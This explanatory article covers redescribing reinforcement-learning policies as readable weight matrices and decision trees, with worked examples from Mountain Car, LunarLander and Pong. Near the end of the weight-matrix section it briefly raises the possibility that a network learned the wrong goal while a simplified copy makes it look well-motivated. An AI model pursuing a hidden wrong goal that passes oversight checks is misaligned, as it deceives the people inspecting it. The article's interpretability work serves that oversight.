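# Redescribing learned decision policies in human-readable features: weight matrices, decision trees and finite-state controllers

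## Policies, histories and what it means to redescribe them

A decision policy is a rule for choosing actions one after another, where each action affects later situations. Autopilots, game-playing programs and treatment protocols all contain one. Engineers often obtain such rules by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts the parameters of a neural network to increase those rewards. The network may perform very well, but nobody can read its rule, which consists of thousands or millions of interacting numbers. Redescribing the policy means writing a second rule that chooses the same actions and uses only quantities a person can name, such as a ball's speed or the last dose a patient received. The second rule can be a table of weights, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, or a small machine with a few memory states.

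People usually redescribe a learned policy so that they can inspect it. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) names driving and medicine as fields where people need to examine a policy before using it.

### The decision problem

At each time step, the controller receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward. The return is the total reward over an episode, such as one game, one flight or one course of treatment. Many authors shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step so that the sum stays finite.

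The observation may show only part of the true state. The standard model for this case is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought from operations research into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. In the version that Sinha and Mahajan (2024) give in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, the hidden state s and the chosen action a determine the probabilities of the next state and the next observation, and a function r(s, a) gives the reward. The controller receives the observations but never s.

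When the state is partly hidden, the best action can depend on past observations. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) uses a standard test of this, the T-maze. An agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a signal shows whether the reward lies up or down at the far end. Many steps later, it reaches the junction and has to turn. It can no longer see the signal, so a rule that reads only the latest observation can do no better than guess.

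A policy π, in the general sense, maps the whole history of observations and actions, h = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), to an action or to probabilities over actions.

A table of this map, with one row per history, would quickly become too long to read. With 10 possible observations and 4 actions, a history after five steps contains six observations and five actions, so there are 10⁶ × 4⁵, or 1,024,000,000, possible histories. Each further step multiplies the number by 40, giving about 10¹⁷ after ten steps. A deterministic policy needs fewer rows because the observations determine its past actions. Only a million of the five-step histories can occur under such a policy, but that number still grows tenfold per step. Many problems also have far more than 10 possible observations; in a video game, for example, each observation is a screen of pixels. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) point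 out in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* that for some objectives, acting optimally can require unlimited memory, in which case no finite table would be enough.

A neural network avoids the problem by computing the action instead of looking it up. A redescription must also compute the action, using steps a person can follow.

### Stating the task

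The original policy, π(h), is the teacher. The task is to find a feature map φ, which turns a history h into a short list of meaningful numbers, and a readable function g, such that g(φ(h)) = π(h) for as many of the histories that matter as possible.

Both parts need a constraint. If φ could be anything, one could define a single feature, "the action the network outputs", and let g copy it. The match would be perfect, but the reader would learn nothing. Less blatant versions of this do occur. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses a neural network to compress the screen of the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man into 16 numbers, then fits a decision tree to those numbers. The first test in one of the trees is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The test is easy to carry out, but nobody knows what feature 13 is, a limitation that Qian, Guo and Zhao acknowledge. They also applied the method to LunarLander,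 a simulated landing craft whose eight observed quantities are physical. The first test there is whether the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, or roughly whether the craft is sinking. Although the two trees have the same form, only the LunarLander tree is a redescription in the sense that matters here.

The choice of φ also limits how closely any g can match the teacher. If two histories produce the same feature values but the teacher acts differently in them, no g can be right about both. In the T-maze, if the latest observation is the only feature, every g makes the wrong turn at the junction for one of the two signals.

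### Features from the present, from a summary, or from a memory

The simplest feature map keeps only the latest observation. A policy that uses this map is called memoryless, or stationary. It suffices when the observation contains what matters, as in LunarLander, where each observation includes the craft's position, speed, angle, rate of rotation and leg contacts. It fails when the observation is a single video frame, which shows a ball's position but not its direction.

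Alternatively, a person can write summaries of the past by hand. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024), which models the decisions of clinicians rather than those of a trained network, describes two ways to do this. Truncation keeps the last few steps, while aggregation reduces the whole past to a maximum, sum or mean. In the paper's example, an arthritis patient has disease-activity scores of 4.7, 10.5, 7.2, 8.4 and 9.1 over five visits. A window of three visits omits the peak of 10.5, whereas the maximum records the peak but not when it happened. A longer window can retain both, but the number of possible contents grows exponentially with its length. With 10 possible observations, a window of m steps has 10ᵐ possible contents, and Eberhard and colleagues prove that the complexity of learning arbitrary functions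 of a window grows at the same rate.

The remaining option is a memory updated at each step by the rule m′ = u(m, a, o), where m is the old memory, a the action just taken, o the new observation and u a fixed function. The next action then depends on m′ alone. As Sinha and Mahajan note, this scheme covers the sliding window (drop the oldest entry, add the newest) and the finite-state controller, whose memory has only a fixed number of possible values. It also covers the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the history. According to *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019), the belief state contains all the information from the history needed for optimal decisions. Computing it requires a model of the environment and can require a lot of arithmetic. The complete history also counts as a memory, whose update *Agent policies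 from higher-order causal functions* (2025) describes as appending to a list. The line between summaries and memories is not sharp, since a summary such as the highest score so far can also be maintained by the update m′ = max(m, o).

For the present purpose, a good memory is one whose contents a person can interpret. The memory trace that Eberhard and colleagues propose is a running average, z′ = λz + (1 − λ)o, with λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, the opening signal of the T-maze still has a weight of about 0.043 in the average eight steps later. They prove that under mild conditions (a rational λ and linearly independent observations) two different finite histories never produce the same trace. The trace therefore contains the entire past, but most of that past is in far-off decimal places, and a person looking at the trace would learn little more than "mostly corridor lately".

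A controller that keeps a memory needs clearly less computation than one that re-reads its history. The second kind reads t entries at step t, or T(T + 1)/2 over an episode of T steps. For a thousand steps that is 500,500 readings, compared with 1,000 memory updates. The memory also takes a constant amount of storage. However, the controller can never recover what an update has discarded, and the reader has to understand two rules, u and g, instead of one.

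### Two readable forms for g

A weight matrix has one row for each action and one column for each feature, plus a column of constants. The policy multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up each row together with its constant, and takes the action whose row has the highest total. With k actions and d features, the matrix holds k(d + 1) numbers, and one decision takes about k·d multiplications. LunarLander has four engine commands and eight features, which makes 36 numbers and 32 multiplications. In one state that Qian and colleagues work through, the totals are −1.93 for doing nothing, 0.82 for the left engine, 0.50 for the main engine and 0.62 for the right engine, so the policy fires the left engine.

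Adding the same amount to every entry in a column of such a matrix changes no decision, so a single weight means little by itself. The information is in the differences between rows.

When the action is itself a quantity, such as a force, one row is enough and the weighted sum is the action. This does not work when the numbers are only labels for the actions. In LunarLander, "fire main engine" is action 2 and "fire right engine" is action 3, but firing the right engine is not a larger amount of firing the main engine. Qian and colleagues fitted a single sum to the action's number there and rounded the result. For one teacher, the craft crashed and the return was −258.1% of the original.

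A decision tree asks a yes-or-no question about the features, moves to one of two branches depending on the answer, and continues until it reaches a leaf that names an action. Each new test turns one leaf into two, so a tree with L leaves has exactly L − 1 tests. One decision uses at most as many tests as the tree is deep. A tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, yet if it is well balanced it needs only ten of them for any decision. (If it is completely lopsided, it may need all 1,023.)

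*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) gives a very small example, a decision tree derived from recordings of people flying a simulator. The tree controls the elevator during take-off and has two tests and three leaves. If the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon or the airspeed is zero, the tree holds the stick level. Otherwise, it pulls the stick back hard.

Decision trees usually compare one feature with one threshold at a time, so they need many tests to approximate a rule like "push right when angle plus speed exceeds zero", which a weight matrix can express directly. But a tree needs just two tests to select an action only in the middle range of a feature, and a weight matrix for two actions cannot represent that rule.

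A better feature can help either form. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree that balances a pole receives one extra hand-made feature, the "urgency" of the pole's situation, which lets it approximate slanted boundaries at a depth of only seven. This moves some of the complexity from g into φ, so the tree is harder to understand than its depth suggests for a reader who does not know how urgency is defined. The tree also still jumps between fixed outputs, and the resulting jitter in the control signal could wear out real machinery.

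### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to find g is behaviour cloning. This method runs the teacher for many episodes and records, at every step, the features φ(h) and the action a that the teacher chose. It then fits g to these pairs like any classifier, by minimizing the average penalty for predicting an action other than a. *POETREE* (2022) defines behaviour cloning this way for cases where the latest observation reveals the full state. Replacing the observation with φ(h) extends the definition to cases where it does not.

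Cloning predates deep reinforcement learning, and it first copied people. In the flight study that Bain and Sammut describe, three subjects each flew the same plan 30 times, producing about 90,000 recorded events. C4.5, a program that grows decision trees, then built separate trees for the elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps in each of seven stages of the flight. To find the smallest rule that could still fly the simulated plane, the researchers turned the trees into program code, let them fly, and pruned them progressively until the plane went out of control. Insight was sometimes the main goal from the start. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (1997), for example, treats cloning as a way to understand skills that operators can demonstrate but cannot fully describe.

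A trained network is a much more convenient teacher than a pilot. It can run for as long as needed, and one can query it for its action in any situation, including those it would never reach by itself. Qian and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes per environment.

The main weakness of plain cloning is that the recordings cover only the situations that the teacher reaches. If the clone makes a small mistake, the plane may drift to an attitude that no recording contains. Nothing in the data constrains what the clone does there, so it is likely to make a second mistake that takes the plane further from the recorded situations. Bain and Sammut report that clones can fail entirely outside the range of their training data. One simple precaution is to disturb the teacher while recording, as the pole-balancing study did, so that the data include recoveries. A more thorough one is to collect the teacher's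 answers in the situations that only the clone reaches.

### Fidelity and return

Two numbers describe how well the result works. Fidelity is the share of situations in which the redescription chooses the teacher's action. Return is the reward that the redescription collects when it is in control. It is tempting to treat them as two measurements of the same thing, but they can come apart completely. Take a car that earns a return of 1 for reaching the end of a road 100 steps long with a single bend in it, and measure agreement along the teacher's own drive:

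| Redescription | Fidelity | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the teacher everywhere except at the bend, where it drives straight on | 99% | 0 |
| Steers exactly like the teacher but sounds the horn on 40 steps where the teacher does not | 60% | 1 |

Real cases show the same pattern. Qian and colleagues fitted a decision tree and a weight matrix (by logistic regression) to one LunarLander teacher. The tree agreed with the teacher in 78.0% of states and the matrix in 73.0%, but the tree earned 45.6% of the teacher's return while the matrix earned 198.4%. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, report a LunarLander tree that scored 233 against its teacher's 149, perhaps because the teacher had overfitted. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, their tree scored 5,023 against the teacher's 8,898, and they suspect that their limit of 1,024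 leaves was too low for such a complex task.

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary measure, which is reasonable for someone who wants to deploy the tree or the matrix in place of the network. But a redescription is meant to show what the network does, so fidelity has to come first. A rule that earns twice the network's return is evidently describing some other policy. Return is still useful for showing whether the rule and the network disagree on decisions that affect the outcome.

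High fidelity can be easy to achieve when the teacher mostly repeats one action. One of the Ms. Pac-Man teachers chose the same action at all 173,506 recorded steps, so a tree with a single leaf matched it perfectly. A fidelity of 90% is impressive if the teacher's most common action makes up 30% of its choices, but if that action makes up 90%, a tree that always predicts it would score the same.

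How well a redescription matches the original policy can also depend on whether it is tested in situations the original reached or in those it reaches itself. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) cloned an expert flight planner into a neural network, which is not a readable policy, but the lesson applies to readable ones too. On held-out recordings of the expert, the clone's first velocity command had a median error of 0.02 metres per second, but when it controlled a simulated quadrotor, it failed all 60 missions. The cause was one of its inputs, the previous command. Swapping that input for the one from another moment changed the clone's output by a median of 0.85 metres per second, while swapping the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01. The expert's commands vary so little from one step to the next that repeating the last one is almost always right on the expert's flights, but on the clone's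 own flights it leaves errors uncorrected. Histories contain past actions, which are often the best predictors of the next one, so any redescription that uses the last action as a feature should be tested in the situations it produces itself.

### Redescribing a policy or training a readable one

One can also train a small tree or weight matrix directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) distinguishes surrogates for an opaque policy from policies that are readable from the outset. Glanois and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for a property of the model itself and "explainability" for an operation that someone performs afterwards. A redescription fits both terms, because someone builds it after training and the result is a policy that one can read and run without the original.

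*Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) argues for training the readable policy directly on reward instead of training it to imitate a teacher. Because decisions come in sequence, an imitator increasingly faces situations different from the teacher's as a task goes on. Training on reward avoids this drift and can still find the best policy of the chosen form. Imitation may miss that policy, because the small tree that agrees most often with a large network is not necessarily the one that performs best.

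This is a good argument if the aim is a readable controller that works. It does not help someone who wants to know how a network already in use makes its decisions, because a directly trained tree is a different policy and may solve the task differently. Of the two approaches, only redescription can answer that question, and the answer is reliable only to the extent that the redescription matches the network. Fidelity is not a concern when the teacher is already a finite table, as with the controllers that Azeem and colleagues take from synthesis tools instead of trained networks. Such a table can be rewritten as trees that agree with it on every input.

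## A weight matrix for driving a car out of a valley

Mountain Car is a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. A car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill from a standstill, so the controller has to rock the car back and forth until it has enough speed. At each step, the controller receives the car's position, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity, between −0.07 and 0.07, where positive means rightward. The bottom of the valley is near −0.5. The controller pushes left, pushes right or leaves the car alone. Position and velocity make up the whole state, so the policy needs no memory.

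*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compares many kinds of redescription and prints a complete linear policy for this task to show what a policy looks like as plain code. To produce the linear policies, the researchers fit a logistic regression to a trained network's actions, adjusting the weights to give those actions the highest possible probability. In some runs they use DAgger, a procedure that adds the network's actions in states the linear policy reaches by itself to the training data, then refits the policy.

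The printed policy has nine numbers:

| Action | Position | Velocity | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969 | −30.830 | 0.575 |
| No push | −0.205 | 22.592 | −0.630 |
| Push right | −0.763 | 8.237 | 0.054 |

### From nine numbers to one rule

Suppose the car is at position −0.5 and moving right at 0.02. The score for pushing left is 0.969 × (−0.5) − 30.830 × 0.02 + 0.575, which is −0.526. The other two scores are −0.076 for no push and 0.600 for pushing right, so the policy pushes right. If the car is at the same position but moving left at 0.02, the scores are 0.707, −0.979 and 0.271, and the policy pushes left.

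Subtracting the "push left" row from the "push right" row gives the general rule behind these two cases:

right − left = −1.732 × position + 39.067 × velocity − 0.521

Pushing right scores higher than pushing left when this is positive, which happens when the velocity is above 0.0443 × position + 0.0133. At position −0.5, the threshold is −0.009, which is close to zero, so the policy pushes roughly in the direction the car is already moving.

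The threshold changes with position. At position −1.0, high on the left slope, it is −0.031, so the policy starts pushing right while the car is still rolling slowly left. At 0.2, on the right slope, it is 0.022. If the car is climbing more slowly than that, the policy pushes it back down, presumably for another run-up.

The policy rarely chooses "no push". At position 0, "no push" scores higher than pushing right only at velocities above 0.048, when the car is already moving fast towards the goal. At position −0.5, the velocity would have to be above 0.067, which is nearly the maximum.

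### Reading and misreading the weights

Because only the differences between rows count, three of the nine numbers are redundant. Subtracting the "push left" row from all three rows turns that row into zeros and leaves six numbers: −1.174, 53.422 and −1.205 for no push, and −1.732, 39.067 and −0.521 for pushing right. This matrix makes the same decisions. The velocity weight for pushing left changes from −30.830 to 0, but velocity matters as much as before. Each column of the printed matrix adds up to zero, apart from rounding, probably because logistic regression software usually penalizes large weights and the centred matrix has the smallest weights of all the equivalent ones. If only the winning action matters, one can also multiply all the numbers by any positive constant.

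Weights are comparable only when their features share a scale. In the difference above, the velocity weight is about 23 times the position weight. But velocity spans only 0.14 units and position spans 1.8, so across their full ranges velocity can change the difference by 5.5 and position by 3.1, a ratio of less than two. The usual remedy is to standardize each feature before fitting, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

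When two features usually change together, weight can be moved from one to the other with little effect on the weighted sum. Qian and colleagues fitted a single weighted sum to a LunarLander policy, with weights of −0.536 for contact of the left leg and −1.12 for contact of the right. When both legs touch the ground, only the total of −1.656 affects the sum. The data can separate the two weights only through moments when one leg touches, so the rarer those moments are, the less precisely each weight is determined.

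They also give two linear descriptions of one network that balances a pole on a cart (the CartPole task), one from their own method and one from an earlier method called SILVER. SILVER's description gives the pole's angle and its rate of rotation equal weights, while theirs gives the angle 6.5 times the weight of the rate. The two perform comparably, perhaps because angle and rate vary together in the recorded states, or perhaps because balancing the pole does not require a precise ratio. In either case, the weights in one formula are not enough to conclude that the network relies 6.5 times as much on the angle as on the rate.

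A large weight on a feature also doesn't show that the feature causes the network's actions. Changing the velocity changes the matrix's output by construction, but it may not change the network's output in the same way, because a feature can get a large weight merely by being correlated with whatever the network really uses. When the teacher is a network, this is easy to check by feeding it two states that differ only in that feature and comparing its actions.

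The opposite mistake is to ignore a feature because its weight is small. Qian and colleagues measured how strongly each feature affects their LunarLander networks, using Shapley values, which average the change in a network's output when a feature's value becomes known. Vertical velocity had the largest effect in all three networks, but in the weighted sum fitted to one of them, its weight is −0.029, compared with −1.19 for altitude. This is probably because the sum predicts the action's number, from 0 to 3. A fast descent calls for the main engine, which is action 2, so the prediction has to rise if the alternative is action 0 or 1 and fall if it is action 3, and these effects can cancel.

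### One row per action

This numbering problem explains most of the difference between the weight matrices and the single sums that Qian and colleagues fitted. The table shows the return of each as a share of its teacher's. PPO, DQN and A2C are the algorithms that trained the teachers.

| Task | Teacher | Weight matrix | Single sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | 87.1% | 41.9% |
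| RoadRunner | PPO | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander | PPO | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander | A2C | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander | DQN | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The single sum can choose the wrong action because least-squares fitting averages. In LunarLander, the average of "left engine" (1) and "right engine" (3) is "main engine" (2). If the learned policy fires the left engine in some states and the right engine in similar ones, the fitted policy fires the main engine. The sum can still look fine in individual states, as in one example where it comes to 2.02, which rounds to the main engine. RoadRunner, another Atari game, has 18 actions and therefore many more such errors. The single sum works in CartPole, which has only two actions and so none numbered between them.

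The Atari rows of the table show that a weight matrix can preserve much of a network's return. The columns of that matrix are the 16 unnamed features, so these results are not evidence that people can read it.

### Copying the decisions that matter

A small matrix cannot match a large network everywhere, and the fitting method determines where the errors fall. Plain behaviour cloning treats all mistakes alike, while *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) weights them by how much they reduce performance. Its motivating example is a trading program. Most of the time prices hardly move, and it makes little difference whether the program buys. A few moments bring most of the profit, so a simplified policy should copy the program's decisions correctly at those moments, even if it gets many quiet ones wrong.

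They measure the loss in expected return with the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q(s, a) is the teacher's expected return if it takes action a in state s and then acts as usual, and V(s) is its expected return if it acts as usual from state s onward. If the teacher always takes the action with the highest Q, its own choice has an advantage of zero, and every other action has an advantage of zero or less.

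The method, called EXPLAIN, works as follows:

1. Run the teacher for a few episodes and record each state, the action taken and the Q value of every available action.
2. Set up a weight matrix whose row totals become probabilities through the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its total.
3. Compute how to change the weights to raise the average advantage of the matrix's actions.
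4. Compute how to change them to bring the matrix's probabilities closer to the teacher's, which is the behaviour-cloning part.
5. Move the weights in a combination of the two directions, with a factor η setting the strength of the cloning part, and repeat from step 3.

The teacher is needed only for the first step. DAgger, by contrast, has to keep querying it.

The two parts come from a mathematical bound, which Dispoto and colleagues adapt from earlier work on improving policies safely:

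return of matrix − return of teacher ≥ average advantage − γ / (2(1 − γ)³) × D²

Here γ is the factor that discounts later rewards, and D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, summed over actions. The bound justifies including both terms, but it is too loose to guarantee much. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no return can exceed 100, yet the last term is about two million if two deterministic policies disagree in even one state, because D is then 2. The algorithm replaces the large constant in that term with the tunable factor η, and the maximum over states with a sum of squared differences.

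They tested the method on three tasks. One was a pole-balancing task with 100 numbered actions, where the force is three times the sine of a value between 0 and 4π, so several action numbers produce almost the same force. Behaviour cloning penalizes the matrix for choosing a different number with the same effect, but the advantage shows that the two are equivalent. With 3, 5 or 10 recorded episodes, cloning alone came close to the teacher's return, and adding the advantage raised the average and reduced the variation between runs. In Mountain Car with 50 levels of force, both versions came close to the teacher. Small errors do little harm there, so cloning was enough. The paper reports all these returns only as curves.

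The Mountain Car weights that Dispoto and colleagues display are less readable than Kohler's. With 50 actions, two features and a constant, a full matrix has 150 numbers. Dispoto and colleagues associate the high position weights of the first actions with pushing left to build momentum, and the last action with pushing right afterwards. This is plausible, but the weights encode only a preference for one push over another at a given position and velocity, so the plan to build momentum is the reader's inference. Since force is a continuous quantity, a single row of three numbers would have been more natural, and they list an extension to continuous actions as future work.

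The trading task gives the clearest result. The teacher was a set of large tree ensembles rather than a neural network, with one ensemble per action to estimate that action's value. It could buy one unit of an asset, sell one short or do nothing, based on times, prices and volumes from an order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. Standard importance scores rated most of the features as important, but two stood out in the weight matrix: the volume of the best offers to buy and the volume of the best offers to sell. Their weights were nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, and both signs flipped between the "buy" row and the "sell short" row. Subtracting one row from the other gives a simple rule, to buy when the best offers to buy have more volume than the best offers to sell and to sell short otherwise, which makes a profit as long as trading is free.

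That rule simplifies the teacher twice, because the matrix is already an approximation and its readers then dropped the smaller weights by eye. The method also deliberately lets the matrix differ from the teacher where the choice of action hardly affects the return, so their agreement in quiet markets needs a separate check.

### Adding columns

In a plain weight matrix, the boundary between two actions is a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two features. Extra columns for nonlinear terms can bend this boundary. A column for f² allows a score such as 1 − f², which is positive only when f is between −1 and 1, so the matrix can select an action in the middle range of a feature. A column for position × velocity lets the effect of velocity depend on the car's position.

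A difference such as f₁ − f₂ adds nothing if both features already have columns, since weights of 1 and −1 produce it. It helps when f₂ is an earlier observation that the matrix would not otherwise receive. For example, the current position minus the previous one is a velocity. The "urgency" feature that *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* gives its tree would also be redundant in a weight matrix, because it imitates a proportional-derivative controller, which adds an error and its rate of change with fixed weights.

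The number of columns grows quickly with the number of features. With d features, there are d squares and d(d − 1)/2 products of different features, or d(d + 1)/2 quadratic terms. Mountain Car has 3 and LunarLander has 36. With its linear terms and constants, a quadratic LunarLander matrix would have 45 columns and 180 numbers. Few people would want to read a matrix that large, so these methods also remove columns.

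Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024), in *SINDy-RL*, do this to a trained network. They choose a library of candidate terms, such as polynomials, and fit the network's average action as a weighted sum of them. Then they delete every term whose weight is below a threshold, refit the rest and repeat. They run this procedure on many resampled versions of the data, leaving out some candidates each time, and keep the median of each weight, so a term that drops out of more than half of the fits disappears.

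The policy is fitted to states from simulated runs of the network and to nearby states, because a grid over all combinations of values would include many that are physically impossible. In one of the test tasks, the controller rotates a cylinder in a flowing liquid to reduce its drag, observing only the lift and an estimate of the lift's rate of change. Zolman and colleagues report that the fitted policies perform comparably to the networks, give smoother control and are orders of magnitude smaller.

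Terms in a polynomial library can be highly correlated. For values spread evenly between −1 and 1, x and x³ have a correlation of 0.92. Either may remain after the deletions, so even in a short final formula, x³ is weak evidence that the network responds to the cube of x.

Botteghi and Fasel (2024), in *Parametric PDE Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable L0-Sparse Polynomial Policies*, produce similar formulas, but they train them directly on reward. These are not redescriptions, because there is no teacher. Botteghi and Fasel prefer this route because fitting a formula to a finished network can introduce an additional error. One of their tasks is to calm a wave equation that describes flame fronts, using eight sensors, eight actuators and one known parameter μ of the equation. Nine inputs and terms up to the third degree give 220 columns, or 1,760 weights for the eight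 actuators. A penalty on the number of non-zero weights, whatever their size, then removes most of them. The printed rule for the fourth actuator has six terms:

a₄ = tanh(−7.524 m₄ + 0.226 m₃² − 2.128 m₃m₇ − 2.659 m₈μ − 0.691 m₁μ² − 0.317 μ³)

The m's are sensor readings, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The first term opposes whatever sensor 4 measures. Botteghi and Fasel cite m₁, the reading of a distant sensor, as a sign that non-local information is essential. This is weak evidence, because μ never exceeds 0.25, so the multiplier of m₁ is at most 0.043, compared with 7.524 for m₄. The m₈ term is better evidence, since its multiplier can reach 0.66.

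### Several small matrices

Using a different linear rule in each region of the state space can also bend the boundary. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) applies this to a network trained on a version of Mountain Car in which the force can take any value from −1 to 1. Each region has a defining point, and each state uses the rule whose point is nearest. The method starts with one region, adds another wherever a rule matches the network poorly, and merges neighbours with similar weights. The best result has 32 regions, each with two coordinates and three weights, or 160 numbers in total.

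At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02, the nearest rule is −1.117 × position + 1.050 × velocity + 0.340, which gives a force of 0.92 to the right. If the velocity is reversed, a different rule applies and gives full force to the left. Both directions agree with Kohler's nine numbers, although the teacher and the task version differ. Velocity determines the direction of the force because it selects the rule, even though it contributes only 0.02 to the force of 0.92 and so looks irrelevant judging by its weight.

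The network's average return was 93.48, and the local rules averaged 93.53 over 40 repetitions of the fitting. Their behaviour matched less closely than their returns. Reaching the goal earns 100 and the penalty for pushing is small, so very different successful policies can have similar returns. In the plotted policies, the local rules push left over a much smaller area than the network does. On a second task, steering around a pit to a goal, the network's average return was 16.6 and the rules' was 12.7, partly because the rules sometimes failed to avoid the pit.

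Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the regions are hard to interpret because their borders depend on the positions of all the neighbouring points. *ORCAID* (2026) uses a decision tree whose tests are weighted sums to find regions, then fits a linear rule in each. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) also divides the state space into regions with simple rules, and argues that the fit should use the value of actions as well as imitation, much as Dispoto and colleagues do.

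*SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy of this general kind directly on reward. The policy has eight linear rules and a ninth weight matrix that selects one of them at each step. On HalfCheetah, its average return is 7,310, and it uses 360 of its 1,872 weights for each decision. After training, the paper redescribes only the selecting matrix, as a set of small decision trees.

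Vincze and colleagues object to redescribing whole networks, partly because a simplified copy could persuade people that a network acts for good reasons when it has learned the wrong goal. Even a copy with high average fidelity could mislead people this way if the right and wrong goals usually call for the same action. Answering the objection would require comparing the copy with the network in situations where the two goals call for different actions.

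## A decision tree extracted from a network that plays Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and one side scores when the other misses. The return is the player's points minus the opponent's, with a maximum of 21. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) used a method called VIPER to extract a decision tree from a neural network, and both averaged the full 21. They wanted policies that a program could check for safety. Readability was a secondary concern, which helps explain why some of their trees have thousands of nodes. Researchers who propose other ways of building tree policies usually compare them with VIPER.

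The teacher is a deep Q-network, which takes screen images as input and estimates the return of each action (up, down or stay). The tree takes numbers extracted from those images. The paper gives their count as seven but lists eight: the ball's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's paddle. The tree receives information about earlier frames only through these rates of change. If they are computed by subtraction, velocity requires two successive positions, acceleration three and jerk four, so the tree in effect uses information from four frames.

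The feature list leaves out the opponent's paddle. If the network aims at gaps the opponent leaves, no tree built on these features can match its decisions. The perfect score shows that a player can beat this opponent without using the paddle's position, but the network may still use it.

### How small errors add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse how much worse than its teacher a plain behaviour clone can perform when it drifts away from the recorded situations. Suppose the clone disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of the steps along the teacher's path, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over an episode of T steps, the clone's total loss can exceed the teacher's by an amount that grows with T²ε, because one early mistake can raise the loss at every later step.

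They cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. Given the correct previous item, it errs 1% of the time, an average of one mistake in 100 steps. When it works from its own predictions, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps.

Their remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Kohler and colleagues also used in some of their runs. In full, it works as follows:

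1. Run the teacher, record its actions and fit a first policy to them.
2. Let the fitted policy take control, and record what the teacher would have done in each state it reaches.
3. Add these records to all the earlier ones and fit a new policy to the whole collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that does best on validation.

Step 2 suits a network better than a human teacher, who would have to name the right action while somebody else steers.

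The benefit depends on how well the teacher recovers from the clone's mistakes. If the clone errs with frequency ε in the states it reaches, it loses at most uTε more reward than the teacher, where u is the most reward that a single mistake can lose when the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to T. But in some states, which Bastani and colleagues call critical states, one wrong action forfeits all later reward, as when a balanced pole falls over. Then u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain cloning.

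### Weighting states by the worst mistake

DAgger treats a mistake in a critical state like any other, although a Q-network already contains an estimate of what each mistake would cost. VIPER uses this estimate to give every state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V and Q are the teacher's expected returns, as in the advantage, and the minimum picks out the worst available action. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst mistake one can make in s. The procedure is DAgger with one extra step:

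1. Play a number of games with the current policy, starting with the teacher itself, and label every state with the teacher's action.
2. Add these pairs to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from all the data, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to the weight of its state.
4. Fit a decision tree to this training set with CART, a standard tree-growing program.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new tree in control. At the end, keep the best tree from any round.

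For Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 games each.

To see the effect of the weights, suppose that in 95 of 100 recorded states the ball is far away and the worst action lowers the score by 0.02 points. In the other 5, the critical states, the ball is about to pass the paddle and the worst action lowers the score by 1.9 points. The 95 states have a total weight of 1.9 and the critical states 9.5, so the critical states make up 83% of the new training set instead of 5%. If one tree errs in 20 of the 95 states and another errs in a single critical state, the first tree makes more errors but has the lower weighted error, 0.4 against 1.9.

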